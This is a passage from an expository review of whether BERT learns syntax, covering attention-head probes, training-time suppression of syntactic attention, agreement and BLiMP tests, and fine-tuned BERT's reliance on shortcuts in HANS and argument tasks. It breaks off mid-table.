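Here αᵏᵢⱼ is the attention weight from i to j in head k, and wₖ and uₖ are learned numbers that set how much head k counts in each direction. This probe found 61% of parents. A second version varies how much each head counts depending on the two words, so the article head can count for more when one of them is "the". This version found 77%. A small network that used word identities and distances but no attention found 58%. The second version found only 30% when it used attention from a BERT with untrained layers.

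Clark and colleagues note that their probe's score of 77% is close to the structural probe's 80% or so, and suggest that BERT's vectors contain little syntax beyond what its attention weights show. The comparison is rough, as they acknowledge, because the structural probe uses one layer and ignores the direction of links, while their probe uses every layer and must predict the direction.

### What most heads do instead

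Much of BERT's attention has no obvious connection with grammar. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT-base, more than half of it goes to the separator marker. Clark and colleagues suspect that this is how a head does nothing when its function isn't needed. In support, they calculated that from layer 5 upwards, small changes in the attention to separators would make almost no difference to BERT's word predictions. Other heads attend by position. Four put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one.

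Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, estimated how many of BERT's attention patterns might reflect linguistic structure. They sorted about 400 attention maps (the full grid of one head's weights for one input) by hand into five types, then trained an image classifier to sort the rest. Four types are simple: attention to special markers, attention to neighbouring tokens, a mixture of the two, and attention spread within one of two input sentences. Only the fifth type, which varies with the input, seemed likely to reflect linguistic structure. It made up between 32% and 61% of the maps, depending on which task they had fine-tuned BERT for. These figures are an upper limit on the share of maps that track grammar, since a pattern can vary with the input for other reasons.

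Kovaleva and colleagues also looked for heads that link verbs to their subjects, but the candidates turned out to attend to neighbouring tokens. English subjects are often right next to their verbs, so a head that tracks subjects is hard to distinguish from one that attends to neighbours. This is a reasonable concern for subjects, for which the best heads beat the positional rule by only 13 and 20 points, but less of one for objects, which usually have an article between them and the verb. According to Rogers and colleagues, Lin and colleagues had similar trouble with agreement, finding attention weights that were close to uniform, though somewhat sensitive to distracting nouns.

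### Whether attention shows what a model relies on

A high attention weight doesn't prove that a word matters to the model's output. If the word's value vector is very small, even a large weight adds little to the head's output, and later layers may not use what the head adds. Above the first layer, the vector at the position of "keys" also contains information from other words, so attention to that position isn't attention to "keys" alone.

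Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often failed to correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. They also found alternative weights that left predictions unchanged, but these did poorly on a simple test of whether the weights carried useful information. Their tests used recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, not BERT. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes the dispute as unresolved.

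The argument is only partly relevant to syntax. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the studies in this debate were about which input words were responsible for a prediction. Clark and colleagues were studying what BERT had learned, so for them a head that finds objects is a discovery about BERT even if a later task never uses it. This defence is reasonable, but it still means that the heads alone can't show that BERT uses syntax.

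To test whether BERT needs a particular attention head, Kovaleva and colleagues disabled it by making it attend equally to every token. They had found two heads that link a word to the participants in the situation it describes, such as "agitated" to "he" in "He was becoming agitated". Disabling either one did not reduce fine-tuned BERT's accuracy on any of their tasks, and disabling some other heads raised it by up to 1.2 points. So the fine-tuned models didn't need either of these heads, though another head might have supplied the same information. The links are also semantic, not strictly syntactic.

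An experiment on Pythia 1B, which unlike BERT reads only from left to right, had a more positive result. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) strengthened the output of three heads involved in connecting a phrase such as "what" to the later position where it is understood. Accuracy on minimal pairs about such sentences rose or stayed the same, and performance on HANS, the test set for syntactic shortcuts, improved.

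### How much syntax a head could extract

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, measured how much syntax is available to an attention head, whether or not any head uses it. Their probe has exactly the form of an attention head. It computes weights from BERT's vectors with its own query and key matrices, and learns to place those weights on the links of the correct syntax tree while BERT stays fixed. A real head in the same position could in principle extract anything this probe can.

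The probe turns its weights into a probability for each possible tree t:

P(t) = Πₜ w(i, j) / Σₛ Πₛ w(i, j)

The numerator multiplies the weights of all the links in t. The denominator adds up the same product for every possible tree s, so that the probabilities sum to one.

Pimentel and colleagues measured the result in bits, where each bit halves the number of equally likely candidates. They used a more powerful parser to estimate that an average English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted 28.0 bits, or 90%, from layer 7 of a multilingual BERT. 31.2 bits would pick out one tree from about 2.5 billion equally likely ones, and 28.0 bits would narrow them down to about nine. The share was 82% for RoBERTa and 89% for ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. The pattern also held in Basque, Tamil and Turkish, but not in an untrained model.

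A restricted version of the probe, with one matrix for both queries and keys, extracted at most 23 bits in English. The structural probe also applies a single matrix to every word, so it may underestimate how much syntax is available to BERT's attention.

Pimentel and colleagues then put the weights of BERT's actual heads into the same formula. None of the heads produced trees close to the correct ones, which agrees with Htut and colleagues' result. An attention head could recover most of the tree from BERT's vectors, but no single head does. The heads might still use the information jointly, as Clark and colleagues' combined probe suggests. The 90% is an upper limit on what one head uses, and the true figure could be far lower.

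### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT-base from scratch and tracked its attention during pre-training, whereas the studies described so far examined fully pre-trained models. At each checkpoint, they found the best head for each grammatical relation and calculated the share of parents that these heads identified together. They also tested the model on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, on which guessing scores 50%.

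The heads' accuracy jumped within a short stretch of training and then levelled off. BLiMP scores began to climb steeply soon afterwards. The same sequence appeared with all three random seeds, which suggests that syntactic attention helps grammatical ability develop. The order alone doesn't establish cause, so Chen and colleagues also intervened in the training.

They parsed the training text automatically and added a term to BERT's usual word-prediction loss:

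L = L(word prediction) + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum covers every pair of words (i, j) that the parse links. For each pair, γ is the largest attention weight from i to j in any head plus the largest from j to i in any head. Training minimises L, so a positive λ penalises attention between grammatically linked words, and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows averages over three seeds.

| Syntactic attention | Word-prediction loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP (%), 100,000 steps | BLiMP (%), 300,000 steps |
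|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74 | 75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67 | 62 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74 | 77 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75 | 76 |

Suppression lowered the BLiMP score by 7 points at 100,000 steps and by 13 at 300,000, though the later figures have standard errors of about 5 points. The promoted model predicted words even less accurately than the suppressed one but still matched normal BERT on BLiMP, which suggests that the drop did not happen simply because the penalty made BERT a worse language model.

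Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability. The suppressed model still scored well above 50%, and they acknowledge that it eventually developed other ways to represent some of the grammar. Grammatically linked words are often neighbours, and the suppressed model also paid less attention to nearby words in general, so some of its errors could come from losing local context. A control that penalised attention between equally close but unlinked words would help to separate this effect from the loss of syntactic attention.

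The amount of syntactic attention also seems to matter less than its presence. Chen and colleagues examined 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds and found no correlation between how well the heads tracked syntax and the models' BLiMP scores. In the promoted model, BLiMP scores began rising sharply before syntactic attention had stopped rising, so they suggest that syntactic attention only has to pass some threshold.

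Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, applied a similar penalty to two-layer versions of GPT-2, and BLiMP scores again fell. But they interpreted the lack of correlation more cautiously, as a sign that the strength of syntactic attention does not explain how much grammar a model learns.

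## How well BERT's own word predictions follow grammar

Researchers can test BERT's grammar by masking a verb and comparing the probabilities that BERT gives to the verb's singular and plural forms. This test doesn't use a probe, so a correct choice can't come from a separate classifier that learned the grammar from labelled examples.

### Agreement across attractors

Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, ran this test on the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues had used for LSTMs. In one sentence, BERT has to choose between "have" and "has" after "several herbs, including peppermint and caraway,". Goldberg expected BERT to do worse than an LSTM because a transformer's only built-in information about word order comes from its position vectors.

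BERT-base chose the right form in 97% of the sentences with one attractor and 97% of those with four. BERT-large scored 97% and 96%. Jawahar and colleagues' trained classifier, by contrast, did no better than guessing on sentences with four attractors. BERT's own output layer evidently uses information at the masked position that the classifier did not.

The test was easier than the one for LSTMs in one respect, because BERT also receives the words after the verb. Goldberg therefore left out "is" and "are", since a noun that follows them can reveal whether the verb should be singular or plural. He also kept only verbs whose singular and plural forms were both single tokens in BERT's vocabulary, which removed some less common verbs.

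A model could also do well by memorizing which nouns and verbs often occur together. To limit this, Goldberg used an existing set of nonsense sentences, in which random words of the same part of speech and inflection replace the content words of real sentences. BERT-base got 83% of these right and BERT-large 80%, compared with 74% for an earlier LSTM. Familiar word combinations therefore explain some, but not most, of BERT's success.

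The third set consists of short constructed sentences that other researchers had already used to test an LSTM and people. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for some of the constructions, with examples.

| Construction | Example | BERT-base | BERT-large | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The author laughs | 100 | 100 | 94 | 96 |
| Inside a reported clause | The mechanics said the author laughs | 83 | 86 | 99 | 93 |
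| Across a prepositional phrase | The author near the guards laughs | 85 | 85 | 57 | 85 |
| Across an object relative clause | The author that the guards like laughs | 89 | 85 | 50 | 85 |
| Reflexive, simple | The author hurt himself | 94 | 92 | 83 | 96 |
| Reflexive, across a relative clause | The author that the guards like hurt himself | 80 | 76 | 55 | 87 |

The comparison is rough, because BERT was given the whole sentence and Goldberg had to drop some items. Still, BERT matches people on agreement across a prepositional phrase or relative clause, where the LSTM scored close to chance. It does worse than people on reflexives such as "himself", especially across a relative clause. BERT-large is often no better than BERT-base.

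BERT's success on agreement extends beyond English. *Does BERT agree?* (2019) tested BERT on four kinds of agreement, including agreement between nouns and adjectives, in 26 languages. BERT was right in 94.3% of all cases. Its accuracy was above 90% in most languages but much lower in a handful.

### Scoring whole sentences

Comparing two forms of one masked word works for agreement, but some minimal pairs differ in several words or in word order. For these, researchers need a score for the whole sentence. A left-to-right model provides one directly, because it predicts each word from the words before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the sentence. BERT doesn't predict words in sequence, so researchers use a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL):

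PLL(S) = Σₜ log P(sₜ | all other tokens of S)

To score a sentence, researchers mask the first token, record the log probability BERT assigns to the original token, and put the token back. They repeat this for each remaining token and add up the results. BERT passes a minimal pair if the grammatical sentence has a higher total than the ungrammatical one.

Suppose BERT gave the following probabilities for "The keys are lost" and "The keys is lost". The numbers are invented, and their natural logarithms are in brackets.

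| Masked word | "The keys are lost" | "The keys is lost" |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 (−0.7) | 0.5 (−0.7) |
| keys | 0.02 (−3.9) | 0.001 (−6.9) |
| are / is | 0.6 (−0.5) | 0.05 (−3.0) |
| lost | 0.01 (−4.6) | 0.01 (−4.6) |
| Total | −9.7 | −15.2 |

The grammatical sentence scores 5.5 higher. The verb accounts for 2.5 of this difference, and the subject accounts for the other 3.0 because "keys" is unlikely before "is". A PLL therefore tests agreement in both directions, whereas Goldberg's method tests only the verb.

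*A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) identifies and corrects a flaw in this method. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and each piece is easy to guess when the other two are visible, so this rare word gets a much better score than it should. When scoring a piece, the corrected method also masks any later pieces of the same word, so BERT has to predict "so" without seeing "uven" or "ir".

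### Results on BLiMP

Linguists wrote the templates for *BLiMP* (2019), and a program filled them with words to produce the minimal pairs. The 67 sets of pairs cover 12 areas of grammar, and human judges checked a sample of the labels. With the corrected score, Kauf and Ivanova report overall accuracies of 84.7% for BERT-base, 85.0% for BERT-large, 86.7% for RoBERTa-base and 87.5% for RoBERTa-large. Accuracies with the original score are up to 1.3 points lower.

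BERT-style models do best on agreement. Some agreement test pairs are easy because the error is visible from two neighbouring words, as in "Rachelle had bought those chair". The models are weaker on rules that depend more on how clauses are arranged, such as those for binding and islands. Binding rules determine what pronouns and reflexives can refer to. "Carlos said that Lori helped him" is grammatical, but "Carlos said that Lori helped himself" is not, because "himself" needs a matching noun in its own clause. Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot move out of. English allows "What did you eat bread with?" but not "What did you eat bread and?"

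BERT is also weak on negative polarity items, such as "ever" and "any". But BERT-style models have scored about 10 points higher than GPT-2 on these items and on islands, possibly because they can use context on both sides of a word.

The benchmark's templates limit what the scores can show. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the sentences for varying little in structure and often being implausible. A model could therefore score well on a set by handling a single sentence pattern, or lose points over an odd combination of words for reasons unrelated to grammar.

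Scoring method can matter more than it does in Kauf and Ivanova's comparison. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian benchmark, tested GPT-BERT, a model trained to predict both masked words and next words. Using context from both directions, one version scored 66.0% with the plain sum of log-probabilities and 72.6% with that sum divided by the number of tokens. Dividing can change the result only when the two sentences have different numbers of tokens, so the 6.6-point gap comes entirely from pairs that differ in length.

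### "Ever" and the words that permit it

"No politicians ever supported the bill" is grammatical, but "Some politicians ever supported the bill" is not. "Ever" is a negative polarity item, so it needs a licensor, a word such as "no" that permits it, in the right part of the sentence. In "The politicians who no protesters met ever supported the bill", "no" comes before "ever" but can't license it from inside the relative clause. People sometimes accept such sentences when they read quickly, but less often when they have more time. Psycholinguists call this a grammatical illusion.

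Shin, Yi and Song (2023), in *Investigating a neural language model's replicability of psycholinguistic experiments*, tested BERT-base on 150 sets of three sentences. In each set, "no" was in the main clause, in the relative clause, or absent. They masked "ever" and measured its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, which is higher for less expected words. Surprisal averaged 1.30 with "no" in the main clause, where it makes "ever" grammatical, 10.6 with "no" in the relative clause, where it doesn't, and 12.2 without "no".

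BERT thus rates "ever" higher with a misplaced licensor than with none, as people sometimes do. But the misplaced "no" lowers surprisal by only 1.6, compared with 10.9 for a correctly placed one. Nearness can't explain this difference, because the misplaced "no" is closer to "ever". Its small effect may come from a simple association between the two words. It's also not clear how closely this effect resembles the human illusion, which disappears with time, because BERT's output has no comparable early and late stages.

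The experiment has a weakness, however. In Shin and colleagues' example, the correct "no" is the first word of the sentence, so BERT could succeed by linking "ever" to an opening "no" without working out the clauses. According to *Compositional and Lexical Semantics in RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT*, Warstadt and colleagues found in 2019 that BERT recognised licensors and polarity items but matched them only when they were in their usual order, which suggests that it relies partly on word order.

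Shin and colleagues also compared different licensors in shorter sentences such as "No scandals have ever generated a large public outcry". Surprisal at "ever" was 0.72 after "no", 1.53 after "few", 1.33 after "only" and 11.9 after "the". People rate "no" as the best licensor, "very few" second and "only" as the weakest. BERT's order matched theirs when Shin and colleagues masked the licensor instead. Surprisal was then 0.93 for "no", 2.95 for "few", 7.42 for "only" and 9.53 for "the". Some of these differences could reflect how common each word is at the start of a sentence, but that can't explain why "the", the most common word in English, had the highest surprisal.

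### Role reversal, scrambled context and negation

The tests in Ettinger's *What BERT is not* come from experiments on human readers and mostly concern meaning, but one of them, on role reversal, also requires syntax. It compares contexts such as "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ____" and "the restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had ____". The word "served" fits the first much better than the second. Both contexts contain the same words, so only their order shows who served whom.

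BERT-large gave the expected verb a higher probability in the right context in 86.4% of cases, and BERT-base did so in 75.0%. Many of the differences were tiny, and when Ettinger counted only those larger than 0.01, the figures fell to 43.2% and 31.8%. BERT's top guess was the expected verb in only about 14% of the sentences. "Served" was its top guess for both orders of waitress and customer, but BERT-large gave it a probability 0.6 lower in the wrong order. Ettinger concluded that BERT can tell the two orders apart but is weak in its knowledge of events or of what the roles imply. Her results support this for most of the sentences, though BERT may have failed to identify the subject in some of the rest.

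In her test with 34 short passages, BERT has to combine information from two sentences to predict a missing word. One passage says that Pablo wanted to cut lumber for shelves and asked to borrow his neighbour's ____. BERT-large's top guesses were "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment". All are singular nouns, as the grammar requires, but none would cut lumber, so BERT failed at inference rather than syntax.

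The scrambling that roughly halved BERT-large's accuracy on these passages also hurt BERT-base:

| Context given to BERT-base | Top guess correct (%) | Expected word in top five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage | 23.5 | 52.9 |
| First sentence shuffled | 14.1 | 36.1 |
| Second sentence cut short | 14.7 | 35.3 |
| Both changes | 8.1 | 22.1 |

The 2020 survey's claim that BERT is insensitive to such changes fits only one result reasonably well. When Ettinger replaced just the object noun in the role-reversal sentences with a generic one, BERT-base's top-five accuracy fell slightly, from 27.3% to 26.1%, while BERT-large's roughly halved.

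The clearest failure is on negation. Both models were wrong on every simple negated statement, although they always preferred the true category when "not" was absent. BERT-large succeeded on more natural sentences, but both models again failed on every negated sentence in a matching set of less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very ____".

Yet BERT's guesses for these simple sentences are mostly grammatical. After "A hammer is an", BERT-large's top five were "object", "instrument", "axe", "implement" and "explosive", all beginning with a vowel. After "A hammer is not a", they were "hammer", "weapon", "tool", "gun" and "rock". BERT follows the rule for "a" and "an" but misses how "not" changes the statement's truth. Its success with "no" and "ever" is consistent with this, because a model can learn where negative words permit "ever" without learning what they mean.

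### How often BERT has seen the verb

Other failures depend on word frequency. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained their own copies of BERT on Wikipedia, so they knew exactly how often each word had appeared. Their main copy chose the wrong verb form in 3.2% of natural sentences and 16.8% of nonsense sentences, similar to Goldberg's results for the original BERT.

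Researchers first tested whether BERT had merely memorised pairs of subjects and verbs. In nonsense sentences, its error rate was 15.6% for pairs that had appeared together in training and 17.6% for pairs that hadn't. In natural sentences, the rates were 3.3% and 8.8%. A model that only remembered pairs would have to guess on new ones and would get half of them wrong. BERT's agreement therefore generalises to new combinations, though not perfectly.

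But BERT often chose the more common form of a verb even when that form was ungrammatical. "Combat", for example, appeared 102 times as often as "combats" in the training text, partly because it is also a noun. In nonsense sentences, BERT was wrong only 2.2% of the time when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the incorrect form. When the incorrect form was at least 16 times as common, BERT was wrong 62.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

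To test whether frequency caused the errors, Wei and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of 60 verbs from the training text. They then put back a set number of these sentences and trained a new BERT each time. When the singular and plural forms were equally common, errors fell steadily as the verbs became more frequent. In other runs, they kept one form's frequency constant and made the other more common, and errors on the first form rose.

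They used two probes to find the cause of the errors. One predicted from the vector at the masked position whether the sentence needed a singular or plural verb, and the other predicted whether a given verb form was singular or plural. For rare verbs, the two probes' combined errors roughly matched BERT's own. Only the second probe got worse as verbs became rarer, so BERT seems to find the subject but fail to distinguish the verb's singular form from its plural. It needed roughly 10 to 100 examples of a verb to learn the distinction.

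Probing could not explain BERT's errors on verbs that have one form much more common than the other. BERT's vectors still encoded which form was plural, but its predictions favoured the more common form. Wei and colleagues leave open whether BERT has an agreement rule that frequency overrides or has no such rule for these verbs. Either way, BERT makes agreement errors, but the cause doesn't seem to be a failure to work out the structure of the sentence.

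### Agreement between implausible words

*Does BERT really agree?* (Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau, 2022) challenges BERT's grasp of syntax more strongly. The researchers generated 10,000 nonsense sentences, such as "The passion that identifies the sellers binds", for each of nine sentence patterns from Goldberg's constructed set. BERT-base did well on the original, meaningful sentences. On the nonsense sentences, it still did well when no attractor came between subject and verb, but fell close to chance when the verb followed an embedded phrase with an attractor.

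BERT also did badly on one pattern without an attractor, the reported clause, as in "The boy knows the girls play". It may have mistaken the noun after "knows" for an object, or for part of a longer phrase such as "the mathematics lessons". When Lasri and colleagues removed the ambiguity by adding "that" after the first verb, BERT succeeded even on nonsense sentences. The same ambiguity may also help explain BERT's relatively low score on reported clauses in Goldberg's test.

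In a second experiment, Lasri and colleagues started from real Wikipedia sentences and replaced one word at a time. In sentences with attractors, replacing the subject made little difference to BERT's performance. Replacing the verb or words close to it could lower performance much more, even when the nearby words belonged to an embedded clause that doesn't affect agreement. They suggest that BERT relies partly on word sequences it saw in training. Consistent with this, BERT often did better on the Wikipedia sentences, which came from its training text, than on new sentences that also made sense.

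These results seem to conflict with Goldberg's, since BERT-base got 81% of his nonsense sentences with one attractor right. But he had only 63 such sentences, and they kept the function words of real sentences, which can reveal a subject's number. Wei and colleagues' nonsense sentences changed only the subject and verb, so the words around the verb still formed natural sequences. Lasri and colleagues' test removes more of the cues in ordinary text, because it replaces all the nouns and verbs and uses only determiners that go with both singular and plural nouns, such as "the" and "my".

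Some of the errors could have come from verbs that are rare or much more common in one form than the other, but this can't explain all of them. The nonsense sentences without attractors used the same vocabulary, and BERT handled most of those well. Its accuracy dropped sharply only when another noun came between the subject and the verb. This failure is the most likely of any in these tests to be syntactic.

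People also find nonsense sentences harder. Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, asked 270 participants to choose the better sentence in minimal pairs built from the same nine patterns. Accuracy was lower on nonsense for almost every pattern, and the drop tended to be largest in sentences with an attractor. So a drop in accuracy on nonsense doesn't by itself show that a speaker or a model lacks syntax.

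However, BERT's drops were generally larger than people's and were concentrated in sentences with attractors. People also had trouble with complex sentences without attractors, such as those with the verb next to its subject inside a relative clause. BERT did well on these, probably because it could match the verb to the noun beside it.

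## Evidence that fine-tuned BERT relies on shortcuts

The strongest evidence that BERT relies on surface cues comes from natural language inference. In this task, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if it rules the hypothesis out, and neutral otherwise. In the MNLI dataset, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him", and "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". A premise that the speaker lives in Carrollton is neutral towards the hypothesis that they have a house there, since they might rent a flat.

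Crowd workers wrote the MNLI hypotheses, and their habits left patterns in the data, such as the word "not" in many contradictions. Some models have scored far above chance on such datasets when given only the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for shortcuts that use both sentences but compare them only superficially.

### Three rules that usually work

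Under the lexical overlap rule, a model answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The subsequence rule is a special case in which the hypothesis appears in the premise as an unbroken string of words. The constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule in which that string is also a complete phrase or clause in the premise's syntax tree.

| Rule | Pair where it works | Pair where it fails |
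|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The authors were supported by the tourists → The tourists supported the authors | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

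Training on MNLI encourages a model to learn these rules. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that fit the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right for 89% of those pairs. The other two rules are right about 95% of the time. Even the exceptions are weak evidence against the overlap rule, because in 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those with another shortcut, such as answering "contradiction" when only the premise contains a negation.

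### What HANS measures

Because the rules usually give the right answer on MNLI, its test set can't show whether a model uses them. McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). For each rule, they wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They made 1,000 sentence pairs from each template by filling in words, for a total of 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments.

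They also tried to rule out other reasons for failure. They paired nouns and verbs plausibly, so a model couldn't reject a hypothesis for being absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". When a template depended on how a verb can be used, such as "believed" followed by a clause, they kept only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant use. HANS has only two labels, so a model's "neutral" and "contradiction" answers both count as non-entailment, and random guessing scores 50%.

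McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, where it reached 84% accuracy. The table shows the same model's accuracy on HANS.

| Rule | Entailment pairs (%) | Non-entailment pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 98 | 16 |

The model answered "entailment" almost every time, as the rules predict. Its average over all six groups is about 55%, close to what guessing would give, but a score of 4% on a two-way choice requires consistently choosing the wrong answer.

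BERT scored 0% on swapped subjects and objects, as with the doctors and the lawyer, and on passives such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which does not entail that the senators helped the managers. It did better on some other constructions, rejecting 39% of the false conclusions drawn from sentences with "and" and half of those drawn from a clause after a word such as "if" or "unless". BERT got 16% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, while three older models trained on MNLI got at most 2%, which suggests that BERT made some use of word order.

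HANS is also harder than MNLI for people. Crowd workers averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers scored about the same on both labels (75% on entailment and 77% on non-entailment), so the three rules probably did not cause their errors.

McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed MNLI rather than BERT. Goldberg had found that the same pre-trained network was good at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling a verb's subject from its object. McCoy and colleagues thought fine-tuning on a much smaller dataset was unlikely to have removed this ability. They thought the examples in MNLI did not show clearly how subjects and objects matter for inference. BERT did well on HANS once they added similar pairs to its training data.

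### Cues in ordinary sentence pairs

HANS uses artificial sentences, so a model's failures there might not reflect how it handles ordinary ones. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested this on MNLI itself. They used a large language model to propose surface patterns, each written as a short program that detects it in a sentence pair. Ten patterns passed statistical tests for predicting a label, including three forms of word overlap, which predicted entailment, and negation in the hypothesis, which predicted contradiction.

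BERT may not use every pattern in the data, so Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model rewrite sentence pairs to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label. They then measured how far the fine-tuned model's probability for the label associated with that pattern fell. BERT-base relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa-base on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although this combination made contradiction far more likely in the data.

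This is more direct evidence than HANS that the cues affect BERT's answers, though it probably overstates each cue's effect. Rewriting a sentence changes more than the target pattern, and when a pair had several patterns, rewriting removed them all at once. In a check of 100 rewritten pairs, the original label was still correct for 94.

### Near-human accuracy on an argument task

BERT's score was misleading on argument comprehension as well as inference. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied a task in which a model receives a claim, a reason, and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect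 to Google. The alternative is that they all do, which would support the opposite claim.

BERT-large reached 77% in the best of 20 training runs, three points below the average for people without training in the task. Niven and Kao were surprised, because the task requires knowledge about the world that nobody had supplied. They suspected that BERT was using words that appear more often in correct warrants than in incorrect ones, and defined two measures for such cues:

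productivity = arguments where only the correct warrant has the cue / arguments where exactly one warrant has it

coverage = arguments where exactly one warrant has the cue / all arguments

The strongest single cue was "not". Across the whole dataset, it appeared in exactly one of the two warrants in 64% of arguments (its coverage), and that warrant was correct 61% of the time (its productivity). On the test set, however, its productivity was only 52%. Choosing the warrant with "not" and guessing when neither or both contained it would score about 52% there, so BERT must also have used other cues. Niven and Kao found many, including "is", "do", "are" and "cannot", and noticed that BERT depended less on "not" than simpler models did.

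Niven and Kao then fine-tuned BERT on the warrants alone. Without the claim or the reason, there was no argument to assess, but the best run still scored 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score to 75%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73%. They add these gains of four and two points to the 71% and conclude that cues explain all of the 77%. This calculation is imprecise, because the scores are the best results of separate models and the gains may overlap. The 71% is much stronger evidence, because BERT reached most of its performance using only cues in the warrants.

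Niven and Kao balanced the cues by adding a copy of each argument with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. Each warrant is then right once and wrong once, so its words alone don't predict the answer. On the balanced dataset, BERT's best run scored 53% and its average was 50%.

Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. However, a model that followed the arguments but missed the negation in the claim would also get one of each pair right and score 50%, and BERT is known to be weak on negation. The fall to chance is therefore weaker evidence than the result with warrants alone. The task also depends more on general knowledge than on grammar, so the results show that fine-tuned BERT exploits cues but don't show that it lacks syntax.

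### One hundred fine-tuned copies

The first HANS scores came from a single fine-tuned BERT. Fine-tuning involves chance, because the new output layer starts with random weights and the training examples come in random order. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) tested how much this matters by fine-tuning 100 copies of BERT-base on MNLI. The copies all started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in those two random factors.

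On MNLI, all the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same label to 93% of the pairs on average. They also did well on the HANS pairs where the rules give the right answer. The table shows their accuracy on the pairs where the rules fail.

| Non-entailment pairs | Lowest copy | Mean | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all types | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
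| Noun inside a prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Passive | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Subsequence, all types | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Constituent, all types | 3 | 13 | 24 |

Accuracy on swapped subjects and objects varied so much between copies that a researcher who trained only one could conclude either that BERT can't tell who visited whom or that it often can. The copies began with the same knowledge of English, so the difference must have arisen in fine-tuning. The 0% in the original HANS experiment came from a single copy, so it is weak evidence about what pre-trained BERT knows.

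The variation doesn't show that BERT avoids shortcuts, though. Even the best copy scored only 16 points above chance on the swapped pairs, and all 100 failed almost completely on passives. The copies also shared errors on ordinary text. For example, all 100 got an MNLI pair wrong in which a man leaves a horse called Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud, and the hypothesis is that he borrows Whitebelly. But these failures describe BERT after training on MNLI. Neither HANS nor the argument task tests the pre-trained network, whose word predictions follow agreement well.

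McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different settings of the weights fit MNLI about equally well, so chance decides which one a copy reaches. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) supports this with an experiment on the same copies. It took the five best and five worst on non-entailed overlap pairs and tested mixtures of their weights:

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ₁ + α θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two copies, and α moves from 0 to 1. If the mixtures do much worse than the two copies, a barrier separates the copies. Barriers were low among the worst copies but high between the worst copies and the best ones. This suggests that the copies that rely on overlap reached a different kind of solution, rather than an earlier point on the way to the same one.

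### Larger encoders and attempted fixes

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) found in *Generalization in NLI* that larger BERT-style models did much better on HANS. They fine-tuned models of different sizes on MNLI, using both a widely used software library and their own training code, and averaged the scores over several runs.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | MNLI (%), own code | HANS (%), library | HANS (%), own code |
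|---|---|---|---|---|
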